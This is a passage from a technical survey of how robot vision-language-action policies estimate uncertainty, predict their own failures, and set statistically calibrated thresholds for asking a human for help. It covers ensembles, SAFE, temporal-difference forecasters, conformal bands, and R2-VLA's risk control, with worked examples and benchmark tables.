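Seligmann and colleagues recommend the combination because it was among the best three methods on nearly every task. On these averages, however, ACC alone matched the combination with X-VLA and beat it with $\pi_{0.5}$. The feature distance often reacted earlier, and it did well when a robot kept repeating the same failed attempt, which can look perfectly consistent from one chunk to the next.

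VLA-FAIL adds 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds that $\pi_{0.5}$ takes to run, and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136. ACC needs overlapping chunks, as STAC does, and the feature distance needs access to the fine-tuning data. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

STAC's results depended heavily on the policy and the setting. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with many kinds of disturbance, it scored nearly 100% with X-VLA and 45% with $\pi_{0.5}$, whereas on the real robots it did better with $\pi_{0.5}$. A developer therefore has to test an uncertainty score on the robot and policy that will use it.

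### Several good actions, or ignorance

Ideally, a robot would ask for help only when its samples differ because the policy can't reliably pick a good action, not because several actions are good.

Rao and colleagues trained a small flow model on six situations, three with one good action and three with two, then tested it on unfamiliar ones. In their illustrated cases, the standard deviation of the samples was 0.08 for a familiar situation with one good action, 0.75 for a familiar one with two, and 0.44 for an unfamiliar one. Any threshold on the spread low enough to trigger a request for help in the unfamiliar situation would also trigger one in the familiar situation with two good actions. They state that the spread of actions carries no information about gaps in the model's knowledge, and that their own score also does not separate uncertainty due to such gaps from uncertainty due to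 having several good actions.

Some other single-model scores have related limits. *LM-X* (2026) trains the policy to output a variance along with each velocity, which avoids sampling, but notes that this variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures how strongly nearby paths converge on the one the policy is following. This reflects the ambiguity of the chunk in progress, not the variety of all possible chunks. A chunk clearly bound for the left handle could therefore count as certain even if other samples go to the right handle, and it could still be wrong.

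Measuring ignorance requires comparing different models. In their 2026 paper on flow-based policies, Römer and colleagues use a small ensemble of models trained on the same data. If two models have both learned that either handle works, they agree about this choice, and their velocities at any given point are nearly the same. In a situation the data do not cover, each model extrapolates in its own way. The velocity-field disagreement between models 1 and 2 is

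$$D_{12} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\big\lVert v^{(1)}(x_\ell,s_\ell) - v^{(2)}(x_\ell,s_\ell)\big\rVert^2,$$

averaged over several noise starts. The points $x_\ell$ lie on the path that model 1 computes, and the final score averages over all ordered pairs of models. With ten steps, the last one has nearly half the total weight.

The formula comes from a standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the total entropy of the ensemble's predictions minus the average entropy of each model's predictions. This difference is at most the average divergence between pairs of models. The paper proves that, for ideal velocity fields, the divergence between two models equals a weighted integral of the squared difference between their velocity fields. For trained networks, this equality is approximate.

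In simulation and on real robots, velocity-field disagreement detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. There is also indirect evidence that it measures the kind of uncertainty that more data can reduce. When Römer and colleagues used the score to choose where to collect demonstrations for three real tasks, final success rose from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.

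The developer has to train and store several VLAs and run them all during the task, which takes a lot of compute and storage. With two models, the formula needs four velocity computations per step for each noise start, compared with one in normal operation. The models can also all make the same mistake. If every model has learned to reach for the blue mug, they will agree even when the blue mug is the wrong choice.

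*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty* makes its ensemble from one trained model. It adds a small random change to selected weight matrices,

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\top},$$

where $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The original model and four altered copies each generate a chunk from the same noise, and the score is the variance among the five. The robot executes the original model's chunk. The method also works for policies such as OpenVLA-OFT that always give the same output for the same input, where sampling would show no spread at all.

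The LIBERO-PRO experiments compared this score with ordinary sampling. Both methods applied the same variance formula to five chunks and differed only in whether the weights or the noise varied. Varying the weights gave an average ROC-AUC of 87%, against 81% for sampling, and did better in all 12 groups of tasks. The largest gain came when objects changed position in LIBERO-Object, where sampling was no better than chance (48%) and varying the weights reached 64%.

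This is good evidence that disagreement between models contains information that samples from one model lack. It is weaker evidence that the score separates ignorance from a choice between good actions, because the episodes had labels only for success and failure. ACE, using ordinary samples, beat the altered models in six of the 12 groups. A choice between good actions can also affect the new score, because a tiny change in the weights can send the chunk to the other handle if the starting noise lies near the boundary between the two handles.

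The changes affect the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that processes images and language, so the copies cannot share that computation as ordinary samples can. But one altered copy is nearly as good as four, with a ROC-AUC of 85%.

The method needs no training, but the developer has to choose $\sigma$ using episodes that include failures. The best value for $\pi_{0.5}$ was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm. On the real arm, setting $\sigma$ to 0.3 lowered the ROC-AUC from 75% to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

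In the final real-robot test, an arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box had to do the same with a black cup. Over 50 episodes, 20 of which failed, the altered models had a ROC-AUC of 86%, sampling 80% and ACE 72%. A detector of unfamiliar observations, the same kind that FIPER uses, scored highest at 95%. That detector was much less reliable across LIBERO-PRO, where its ROC-AUC ranged from 54% to 97%, because many unfamiliar scenes did not lead to failure.

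## Training a predictor of failure on the policy's internal state

A developer who has recordings of a policy succeeding and failing can train a small network on them to predict which episodes will fail. *SAFE* describes such a network for VLAs. The network's input is the policy's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the VLA computes on the way from images to action. One network works across many tasks, including some not in its training data.

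### How SAFE works

1. The developer runs the policy on several tasks and records its hidden state at every prediction, along with whether the episode succeeded. Nobody marks the moment at which an episode went wrong.
2. The program takes the hidden state from the last layer, just before the policy turns it into token probabilities or a velocity. One prediction produces several such vectors, so the program combines them into a single vector $e_t$, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last.
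3. A small network converts the vectors so far into a failure score $s_t$.
4. The robot raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold computed from successful episodes.

SAFE comes in two versions. The first uses a two-layer network $g$ (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that scores each moment separately and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Each term is between 0 and 1, so the total is between 0 and $t$. With $y_i = 1$ for a failed episode and 0 for a successful one, the loss is

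$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big].$$

In a failed episode, the penalty at each step is the amount by which the running total falls short of its maximum. In a successful one, it is the running total. If the terms in a three-step episode are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. The penalties add up to 3.5 if the episode failed and 2.5 if it succeeded.

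The second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 and trains on the cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t)\big].$$

(The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which training would reward wrong predictions.)

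Either version trains in less than a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each prediction. By comparison, sampling ten action chunks instead of one made $\pi_0$ 1.5 times slower and $\pi_0$-FAST 2.2 times slower.

### ROC-AUC and the problem of episode length

Every threshold on a failure score flags some share of the failures and some share of the successes. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second for all thresholds, and the ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the share of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher score, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If three failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two successes score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 83%.

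Because failed LIBERO episodes always run until the time limit, a detector that only counted steps would score 100%. SAFE therefore cuts every episode of a task to the length of the shortest one and uses the detector's highest failure score up to that point.

### Results on tasks outside the training data

The simulated tests used LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robot setups. In LIBERO-10, the predictor trained on 210 episodes from seven tasks, and the other three tasks were held out. In SimplerEnv, each robot had four tasks, one of which was held out. The table gives the ROC-AUC in percent on held-out tasks, averaged over three random splits.

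| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, LIBERO | $\pi_0$ reproduction, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbors | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| Least probable token | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | 61.6 |

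The nearest-neighbor method stores the hidden states of past episodes and checks whether the current hidden state is closer to those from failures or those from successes. It does not train a network.

The average for token probabilities covers only the two token-based models, so it is not directly comparable with the others. On those two models, SAFE still outperforms token probabilities, averaging 77.0% with the MLP and 78.5% with the LSTM. The MLP's lead over nearest neighbors is less certain, because it shrinks from four percentage points to one without SimplerEnv, where each split held out a single task per robot. The hidden state clearly contains information about failure, but these results are weak evidence that a trained network extracts it better than nearest neighbors.

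All the methods did worse on a real robot. SAFE tested them with $\pi_0$-FAST on a Franka arm, using 30 successes and 30 failures from each of 13 tasks and holding out three tasks at a time. The MLP's ROC-AUC was 86.8% on new episodes of tasks seen in training but 64.2% on held-out tasks, where nearest neighbors reached 60.3% and the LSTM 58.7%.

They suggest that failures on the real robot were too diverse to share a common pattern. In LIBERO, $\pi_0$-FAST mostly failed by becoming unstable and moving the arm into odd poses, while OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake, and such failures look similar across tasks.

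### The best forecast is the policy's value function

SAFE trains its score to be high throughout a failed episode, including the part where everything was still going well. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues started from what a prediction in the middle of an episode ought to be. They extended the Brier score to every step:

$$\mathrm{BS}(f,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\big],$$

where $h_t$ is everything observed up to step $t$, $f(h_t)$ is the predicted chance of success, and $Y$ is 1 if the episode eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails.

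Suppose ten episodes have the same history up to step $t$ and seven of them go on to succeed. Predicting 0.7 for all ten gives an average squared error of 0.21, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.25. If a share $p$ of such episodes succeeds, predicting $f$ gives an average squared error of $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $f = p$. The best prediction is therefore the true chance of success given the history so far.

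In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function gives the expected total reward from the current state onward. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, this value is $p$, the probability of success. Learning to predict success is therefore the same as learning a value function, for which there are well-developed algorithms.

### Learning from the next prediction

The algorithm that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues chose is temporal-difference learning. At every step but the last, the training target is the network's own prediction for the next step, a technique called bootstrapping. Only the last step uses the outcome:

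$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t) - f^{-}(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for success, and $f^{-}$ is a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while so that the targets do not shift with every update.

Suppose a robot reaches for a mug, grips it firmly, and drops it just above the shelf. For simplicity, assume each round of training moves every prediction halfway to its target.

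| | Reaching | Gripping | Above the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Target if every step uses the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped target | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Prediction after one round | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Prediction after two rounds | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Training directly on the outcome would lower all three predictions at once, although the robot reached and gripped well. With bootstrapping, the first round lowers only the last prediction, and each later round extends the decrease one step further back. Meanwhile, that last prediction rises again when the robot holds the mug above the shelf in other episodes and succeeds. The earlier predictions therefore reflect an average over many episodes instead of one unlucky drop. However, an error in a later prediction also spreads to earlier ones.

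The next table compares the two kinds of training on held-out tasks, using the same LSTM design and the hidden states that SAFE uses. The results are averages over 21 random splits. The second column gives the approximate Brier score from always stating the policy's overall success rate. (UniVLA here is a different model from the one of that name that Zollo and Zemel tested.)

| Policy and test | Brier, success rate only | Brier, direct | Brier, bootstrapped | ROC-AUC, direct | ROC-AUC, bootstrapped |
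|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69% | 65% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70% | 71% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.09 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68% | 64% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.24 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 86% | 85% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 57% | 68% |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.15 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65% | 83% |

Bootstrapping improved the Brier score in five of the six settings. Direct training scored worse than the constant prediction in four settings, while bootstrapping did so in only one. Bootstrapping ranked episodes substantially better in two settings, $\pi_0$ and the Franka arm, and slightly worse in three. It therefore makes the predicted probabilities more trustworthy, but does not always help a threshold separate failures from successes.

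The MLP gained less from bootstrapping. Compared with the same network trained on cross-entropy, it had a better Brier score in five of the six settings, mostly by small amounts, but a lower ROC-AUC in all six. A network with memory is therefore the better choice for this method.

### Action probabilities become useful again

*SAFE* found that token probabilities detected failure poorly, but tested only fixed summaries of them, such as the average. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead gave a recurrent network the probabilities themselves, step by step, and trained it on outcomes. For OpenVLA, the input was the ten highest probabilities in each action dimension.

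With bootstrapping, this network had a ROC-AUC of 72.7% on OpenVLA's held-out LIBERO-10 tasks, higher than any predictor that used the hidden state. It roughly matched the best of those predictors for UniVLA (70.2%) and was slightly worse for $\pi_0$-FAST in LIBERO-10 (83.4% against 85.9%). On the two real robot arms, it was about ten points below the best.

Much of the improvement came simply from training on outcomes. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the same network reached 72.3% without bootstrapping, whereas the average token probability scored 48%. Bootstrapping mattered most for UniVLA, where it raised the ROC-AUC from 54% to 70%. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the trained network helps developers who can see a model's output probabilities but not its hidden state.

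### Forecasting a failure or finding where it began

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object to labeling every step of a failed episode as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, such labels teach the predictor that the good grasp was a mistake. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, still trains only on episode outcomes, but its main loss compares the single worst moment of a failed episode $F$ with the single worst moment of a successful episode $S$:

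$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{F} + \max_t s_t^{S}\Big).$$

The first loss is zero once the failed episode's peak score exceeds the successful episode's by a margin $m$. A second loss takes the sharpest rise in the score within a failed episode as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. On held-out LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek scored 83% with OpenVLA and 89% with $\pi_0$, compared with 78% and 80% for SAFE's MLP. On a real arm running $\pi_{0.5}$, it scored 91% on held-out block tasks and 97% on held-out kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88%.

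If the score is meant to mark when things go wrong, labeling a good grasp as a failure is an error. If it is meant to forecast the outcome, the label is only noisy, because over many episodes with similar grasps the labels average out to the true failure rate. In another test, Park and colleagues gave every step the episode's label, and balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points. But they trained that version with a margin loss, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities as the Brier score does. The test is therefore evidence against using episode labels at every step to train a detector, but not against using them to train a forecaster.

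A robot needs to ask for help before the damage occurs, but ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy both count an alarm as correct even if it comes after the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore counted only alarms that came no later than the annotated moment of failure. When they trained their LSTM on failed episodes, they labeled every step before that moment as a failure and discarded the later steps. They reasoned that the later steps would teach the network to recognize episodes that had already failed rather than ones about to fail.

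They score each predictor by the average share of failures it catches in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging episodes at random before the first movement would score 20%.

| Held-out tasks | Podolinsky and colleagues | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO-10 | 47.9% | 34.9% | 39.9% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 47.4% | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 42.3% |
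| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0% | 30.1% | 23.5% |
| GR00T, real arm | 25.8% | 25.1% | 20.2% |

GR00T is a VLA from NVIDIA. Leaving out the steps after the failure helped most when the held-out tasks required an entirely new skill, such as stacking. But on the real arm, no method did much better than random flagging. Podolinsky and colleagues did not test Hide-and-Seek, so it is unclear how many of its correct alarms would have come in time.

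### What the predictor picks up from the hidden state

A VLA's hidden state carries information about success, even though the model learns only to imitate actions. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this information with linear probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the features. The probes were trained to predict a value that stayed at 0 throughout a failed episode and rose towards 1 as a successful one neared its end.

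A probe could do well just by recognizing which tasks are hard or how much time has passed. Comparing pairs of moments from the same task at the same time step ruled out both shortcuts, and probes on $\pi_{0.5}$ still put 92% of the pairs in the right order.

Much of the signal, however, comes from what the cameras show. On held-out tasks in LIBERO-Goal, features from $\pi_{0.5}$ explained 55% of the variance in the target, while features from DINOv2 and CLIP, two general image models never trained to control robots, explained 51%. A failure predictor may therefore mostly recognize scenes where failure looks likely, without using any information the policy encodes about its own ability.

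This would be a weakness when the robot competently performs the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues kept the image fixed and swapped the instruction. In the test they report in most detail, the probe scored the correct instruction higher in only 54% of the pairs. A predictor like this could rate a robot as succeeding when it neatly fetches the blue mug, even though the person asked for the red one. SAFE and its successors use more flexible networks, so they may do better, but developers should test this case separately.

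The signal also transferred less well outside LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene. On RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, probes on $\pi_{0.5}$ explained over 80% of the variance in new episodes of familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks they did worse than always predicting the average.

### What it needs, and what it can tell a helper

The predictor forecasts when one policy will fail on tasks like those in its training data. Fine-tuning the policy changes its hidden states, so the developer should then collect new episodes and retrain the predictor. Retraining takes little compute, even with later designs such as *VLA-Scope* (2026), which uses plain logistic regression.

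Better policies produce fewer failures to train on. SAFE dropped one SimplerEnv task because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 episodes and still got only 110 failures in 500 episodes with $\pi_{0.5}$. A predictor trained on such failures learns how the robot fails when its view is partly blocked, which may differ from how it fails in normal use.

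A high failure score also does not mean that help would be useful, because the score only estimates whether the policy will fail if it continues alone. The score should be high when a mug is about to slip and just as high when the mug has already broken, but a helper can save only the first episode. Estimating the benefit of asking for help would require episodes in which someone helped.

Podolinsky and colleagues added a second output that predicts one of ten types of failure, to indicate what kind of help the robot needs. Wrong-object errors, which a person might correct verbally, accounted for 37% of GR00T's failures in LIBERO-X. Failed grasps accounted for 57% of failures on the real arm.

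So far, these predictions are rough. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged accuracy across the types of failure, so that common types did not dominate, and compared it with always guessing the most common type. On held-out LIBERO-X tasks, the predictor scored at most 79% higher than this baseline. If all ten types occur, the baseline scores 10%, so the predictor would score about 18% at best. On held-out tasks with the real arm, it scored only 8% higher than the baseline.

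## Setting the threshold for asking

The robot asks for help when its score crosses a threshold. Two procedures set that threshold with a statistical guarantee. A functional conformal band limits false alarms and needs only recordings of successful episodes. Risk control limits how often the robot and its helper fail together, which is closer to what an owner wants. However, it requires the developer to run the robot with its helper hundreds or thousands of times.

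### A limit that changes during the episode

Most scores rise and fall during a normal episode, and the score of SAFE's MLP is a running total that can only rise. A constant threshold has to be above the highest score of nearly every successful episode, so it is too lenient the rest of the time. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used a threshold that changes over time instead. SAFE and FIPER do the same. The method is called functional because it treats the whole curve of scores from an episode as a single data point:

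1. The developer runs the policy without a helper, keeps the successful episodes and splits them into two groups.
2. From the first group, the program computes the mean score $\mu_t$ and a typical deviation $\sigma_t$ at each time step $t$.
3. For each episode $i$ in the second group, it finds the largest excess over the mean, measured in typical deviations:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

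4. For a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and $n$ episodes in the second group, it takes $\hat q$ to be the excess with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
5. While the robot runs, it raises an alarm as soon as $s_t > \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$.

Versions differ in how they use the episodes. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a failure detector for long tasks, computes the mean and the excesses from the same episodes. This uses scarce data more fully, but the exact proof requires two groups of episodes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues drop the most extreme episodes from the first group before computing the width, so that one unusual success does not widen the band for all later episodes.

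### An example with nine successes

Suppose a robot puts a mug on a shelf in three steps, and the developer wants false alarms in at most 10% of successful episodes. The second group has nine episodes. Since $(9 + 1) \times 0.9 = 9$, $\hat q$ is the ninth-smallest excess, which is the largest of the nine. It comes from an episode with scores of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.22, whose score at the grasp was 2 typical deviations above the mean.

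| | Reaching | Grasping | Placing | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the first group | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Typical deviation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Threshold, with $\hat q = 2$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| New episode: success | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 | None |
| New episode: mug slips | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Placing |
| New episode: wrong mug | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.19 | None |

As with KnowNo's scores, the excess of a new successful episode from the same source is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. The score leaves the band only if this excess is the largest of the ten, which has a probability of 10%. Because the excess is a maximum over all steps, 10% is the probability of at least one false alarm during the episode.

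The band has no such guarantee for failures, because the program never used a failed episode. It flags the slipping mug but misses the wrong mug, for which the scores look normal. If a score had the same distribution in failures as in successes, the band would flag about 10% of failures and miss the other 90%, and the guarantee for successes would still hold. Römer and colleagues say that the guarantee for FIPER's band covers its ability to recognize successes, not failures.

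A constant threshold has the same guarantee if the developer sets it from each episode's highest score. In this example, it would be 0.50, the highest score in the nine episodes, which is too high to flag the slipping mug. In the FIPER experiments, a constant threshold flagged 59% of failures and 13% of successes, while the band flagged 72% of failures and 16% of successes. The constant threshold is simpler, and Römer and colleagues used one per task in their later work on flow-based policies.

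If the three steps were independent, setting a separate threshold with a 10% false alarm rate at each one would cause false alarms in 27% of successful episodes. FIPER's most accurate setting also used a separate threshold for each step, which helps explain its many false alarms.

### How many successes the band needs

As with limits on missed failures, $n$ successful calibration episodes can support a limit on false alarms no stricter than $1/(n+1)$. A 10% limit therefore needs at least nine successful episodes, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. The FIPER experiments used limits from 1% to 10% but had only ten successful episodes for each real task. Even if all ten were used to set the threshold, they could not support a limit below about 9%.

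These are also averages over calibration sets. A single set of nine has a 13% chance of giving a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

FIPER used the same episodes to train its detector of unfamiliar observations and to calibrate it. A network tends to make smaller errors on its training data, so a threshold calibrated on that data can be too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires separate data but report that using the same data for both worked well.

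FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are too high, so if each score has a 10% limit on false alarms, the combination does too. A robot that instead asks when either score is too high could have false alarms in up to 20% of successes, so the developer would have to calibrate each score at 5% to keep the 10% limit. When Römer and colleagues tried this either-or rule with the band, it flagged 98% of failures but also 82% of successes.

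### When the new task is not in the calibration set

A developer who wants one failure predictor for many tasks will usually calibrate it on known tasks and use it on new ones, but the guarantee does not cover the new tasks. *SAFE* tested this on five combinations of policy and benchmark. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of them and was higher on the other three.

With a 15% limit on false alarms, SAFE's MLP flagged 40% of $\pi_0$-FAST's failures in LIBERO after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms must depend mostly on the task and the starting scene. False alarms also exceeded the limit in this combination and two others.

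Conditions can drift even on a familiar task. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) explains that a conformal guarantee does not strictly hold once a robot is in use, because hardware wears, sensors shift and operators change how they behave. It also notes that successive measurements are correlated. Correlation within an episode is harmless because each episode contributes only one number, but correlation across episodes matters, for example when a loose camera affects every episode recorded on the same afternoon.

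Calibration data from real robots take a lot of human time to collect, so Xu and colleagues used only 50 real episodes, compared with 2,000 in simulation. Averaged over their tasks, the best score for each reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots.

### Risk control, step by step

Risk control leaves out the question of whether an individual alarm was right. The developer sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the share of tasks that fail with help available, and tests whether a given threshold keeps to it. Liu and colleagues apply this to VLAs in a system called R2-VLA:

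1. The developer fixes a list of $K$ candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, the robot attempts $N$ held-out task instances. It asks the expert for an action whenever its uncertainty is above the threshold, and otherwise acts alone.
3. The program counts the failures $F$ and the share of decision points at which the robot asked.
4. It computes how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit:

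$$p = P(B \le F), \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \epsilon).$$

5. It keeps every candidate with $p \le \delta/K$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of certifying a threshold that breaks the limit.
6. Among these, it picks the one with the lowest ask rate.

Each candidate threshold must be tested on its own episodes because the threshold affects when the expert steps in, which can change the rest of the episode. For the same reason, a higher threshold does not always mean fewer requests.

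### Two hundred episodes and a 20% limit

Suppose the developer runs 200 episodes for each of ten candidate thresholds and wants to be 90% confident that no more than 20% of tasks fail. Then $\delta = 0.1$, and each candidate has to pass its test at the $0.1/10 = 0.01$ level.

If the true failure rate were 20%, the developer would expect 40 failures. The probability of 26 or fewer is 0.0064, and the probability of 27 or fewer is 0.0110. A candidate therefore passes with at most 26 failures. The robot and its expert have to succeed in at least 87% of the calibration episodes for the developer to certify a success rate of 80%.

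The division by $K$ is called a Bonferroni correction. Each threshold that breaks the limit has at most a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that any of the ten does is at most 10%. With fewer candidates, the test is less strict and takes fewer episodes:

| Candidates | Failures allowed in 200 episodes | Episodes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 200 |
| 3 | 29 | 600 |
| 10 | 26 | 2,000 |

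The test also rejects many thresholds that are good enough. With ten candidates, a threshold with a true failure rate of 15% passes only about a quarter of the time, while one with a rate of 10% passes about 93% of the time. If no candidate passes, the developer needs more data, a better policy or a better helper to certify one.

This guarantee holds with 90% confidence for the developer's own calibration set, whereas the band's guarantee holds only on average. Like KnowNo's guarantee, it holds even when the uncertainty score is poor, but the robot then asks for help more often.

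The limit applies to the average over all tasks in the calibration set. Nine tasks with 89% success and one that always fails would average 80%, so an owner who cares about one particular task needs a separate calibration for it.

### How R2-VLA estimates its uncertainty

R2-VLA starts from RICL, a method that lets a policy adapt to a task without retraining. At each decision point, RICL searches a memory of expert demonstrations for the four moments that look most like the current camera image and gives them to the VLA as additional input. The policy can still fail when the examples are relevant. In one episode, the robot had to put a bowl on top of a cabinet. It retrieved demonstrations of the right task but moved the bowl away from the cabinet.

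Liu and colleagues add a small network that reads the VLA's hidden state just before the first action token. It predicts how far the policy's action chunk $\hat a$ will be from the chunk $a^E$ an expert would choose:

$$u_t^2 = \operatorname{mean}_{h,d}\Big[\big(\hat a_{h,d} - a^{E}_{h,d}\big)/\sigma_d\Big]^2.$$

The mean covers every command $h$ in the chunk and every action dimension $d$, and $\sigma_d$ is the usual variation in dimension $d$. The VLA stays frozen while the small network trains, because otherwise the errors the network has to predict would keep changing. The loss compares logarithms, so it penalizes a prediction of half the true error about equally whether that error is large or small.

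Liu and colleagues deliberately supplied bad demonstrations in 30% to 50% of the training examples, depending on the VLA. The largest share came from a task in the same scene with a different goal. Others came from other tasks or from the wrong stage of the right task. The training target was still the policy's actual error, so the network learned to output a low value when the policy ignored a bad demonstration and acted correctly.

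These examples made the robot's requests more selective. With $\pi_0$-FAST, training on them lowered the average ask rate from 62% to 49% and raised success from 70.5% to 72.0%. Two other VLAs, MiniVLA and OpenVLA, also asked less and succeeded slightly more often.

$u_t$ can be large even when the policy's action would work, as with the pot's two handles, so the robot may ask for help it does not need. Risk control does not remove these requests, but it keeps them from affecting the guarantee.

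### A theorem about uncertainty and failure

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound that links the predictor to task failure. Apart from a negligible term, it is

$$R(\lambda) \le R^{E} + Lc\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,\hat u_t \le \lambda} \hat u_t\Big] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathcal{L}_U}{C}.$$

$R(\lambda)$ is the failure rate with threshold $\lambda$, and $R^E$ is the expert's own failure rate. The sum runs over the steps at which the robot acts alone, and $\hat u_t$ is the predicted uncertainty at step $t$. $T$ is the number of decision points, $\mathcal{L}_U$ is the predictor's average loss, $c$ is any number above 1, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $c$.

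The proof compares the robot with an expert that starts from the same state. As long as both reach the same states, they have the same outcome. Their states can diverge only at a step where the robot acts alone, and the proof bounds the chance of divergence by the difference between their actions.

The theorem assumes that the next state's probability distribution changes by at most $L$ times the difference between the actions. This assumption fails in a simulator without random noise. Two slightly different movements lead to two slightly different states, but the total variation distance used in the theorem is at its maximum whenever the states differ at all. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for training the predictor, but a developer should not use it to calculate a failure rate, and the binomial test does not depend on the theorem.

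### What R2-VLA achieved

The experiments used three token-based VLAs on four LIBERO suites, with 200 calibration instances, ten candidate thresholds and 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues usually set the success target at least five percentage points above the robot's success rate without help. R2-VLA met the target in 11 of 12 settings. It fell short with $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO-Object, where it reached 78.9% against a target of 80%.

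The table shows averages over the four suites for $\pi_0$-FAST.

| Rule for asking | Success | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62.8% | 0% |
| Ask at random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Distance to the retrieved image, with risk control | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Action entropy, with risk control | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Learned uncertainty, with risk control | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The comparison with random requests is the most informative because both rules used the same amount of help. Choosing the moments with the learned predictor added 6.5 percentage points over random requests, and about eight points with MiniVLA and OpenVLA, at ask rates of 21% and 33%. The predictor therefore identifies moments when help is useful.

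Liu and colleagues also report that R2-VLA had the lowest action error while acting alone. They calculate this error using the predictor's own estimates, so a rule that lets the robot act only when the estimate is low will automatically score well.

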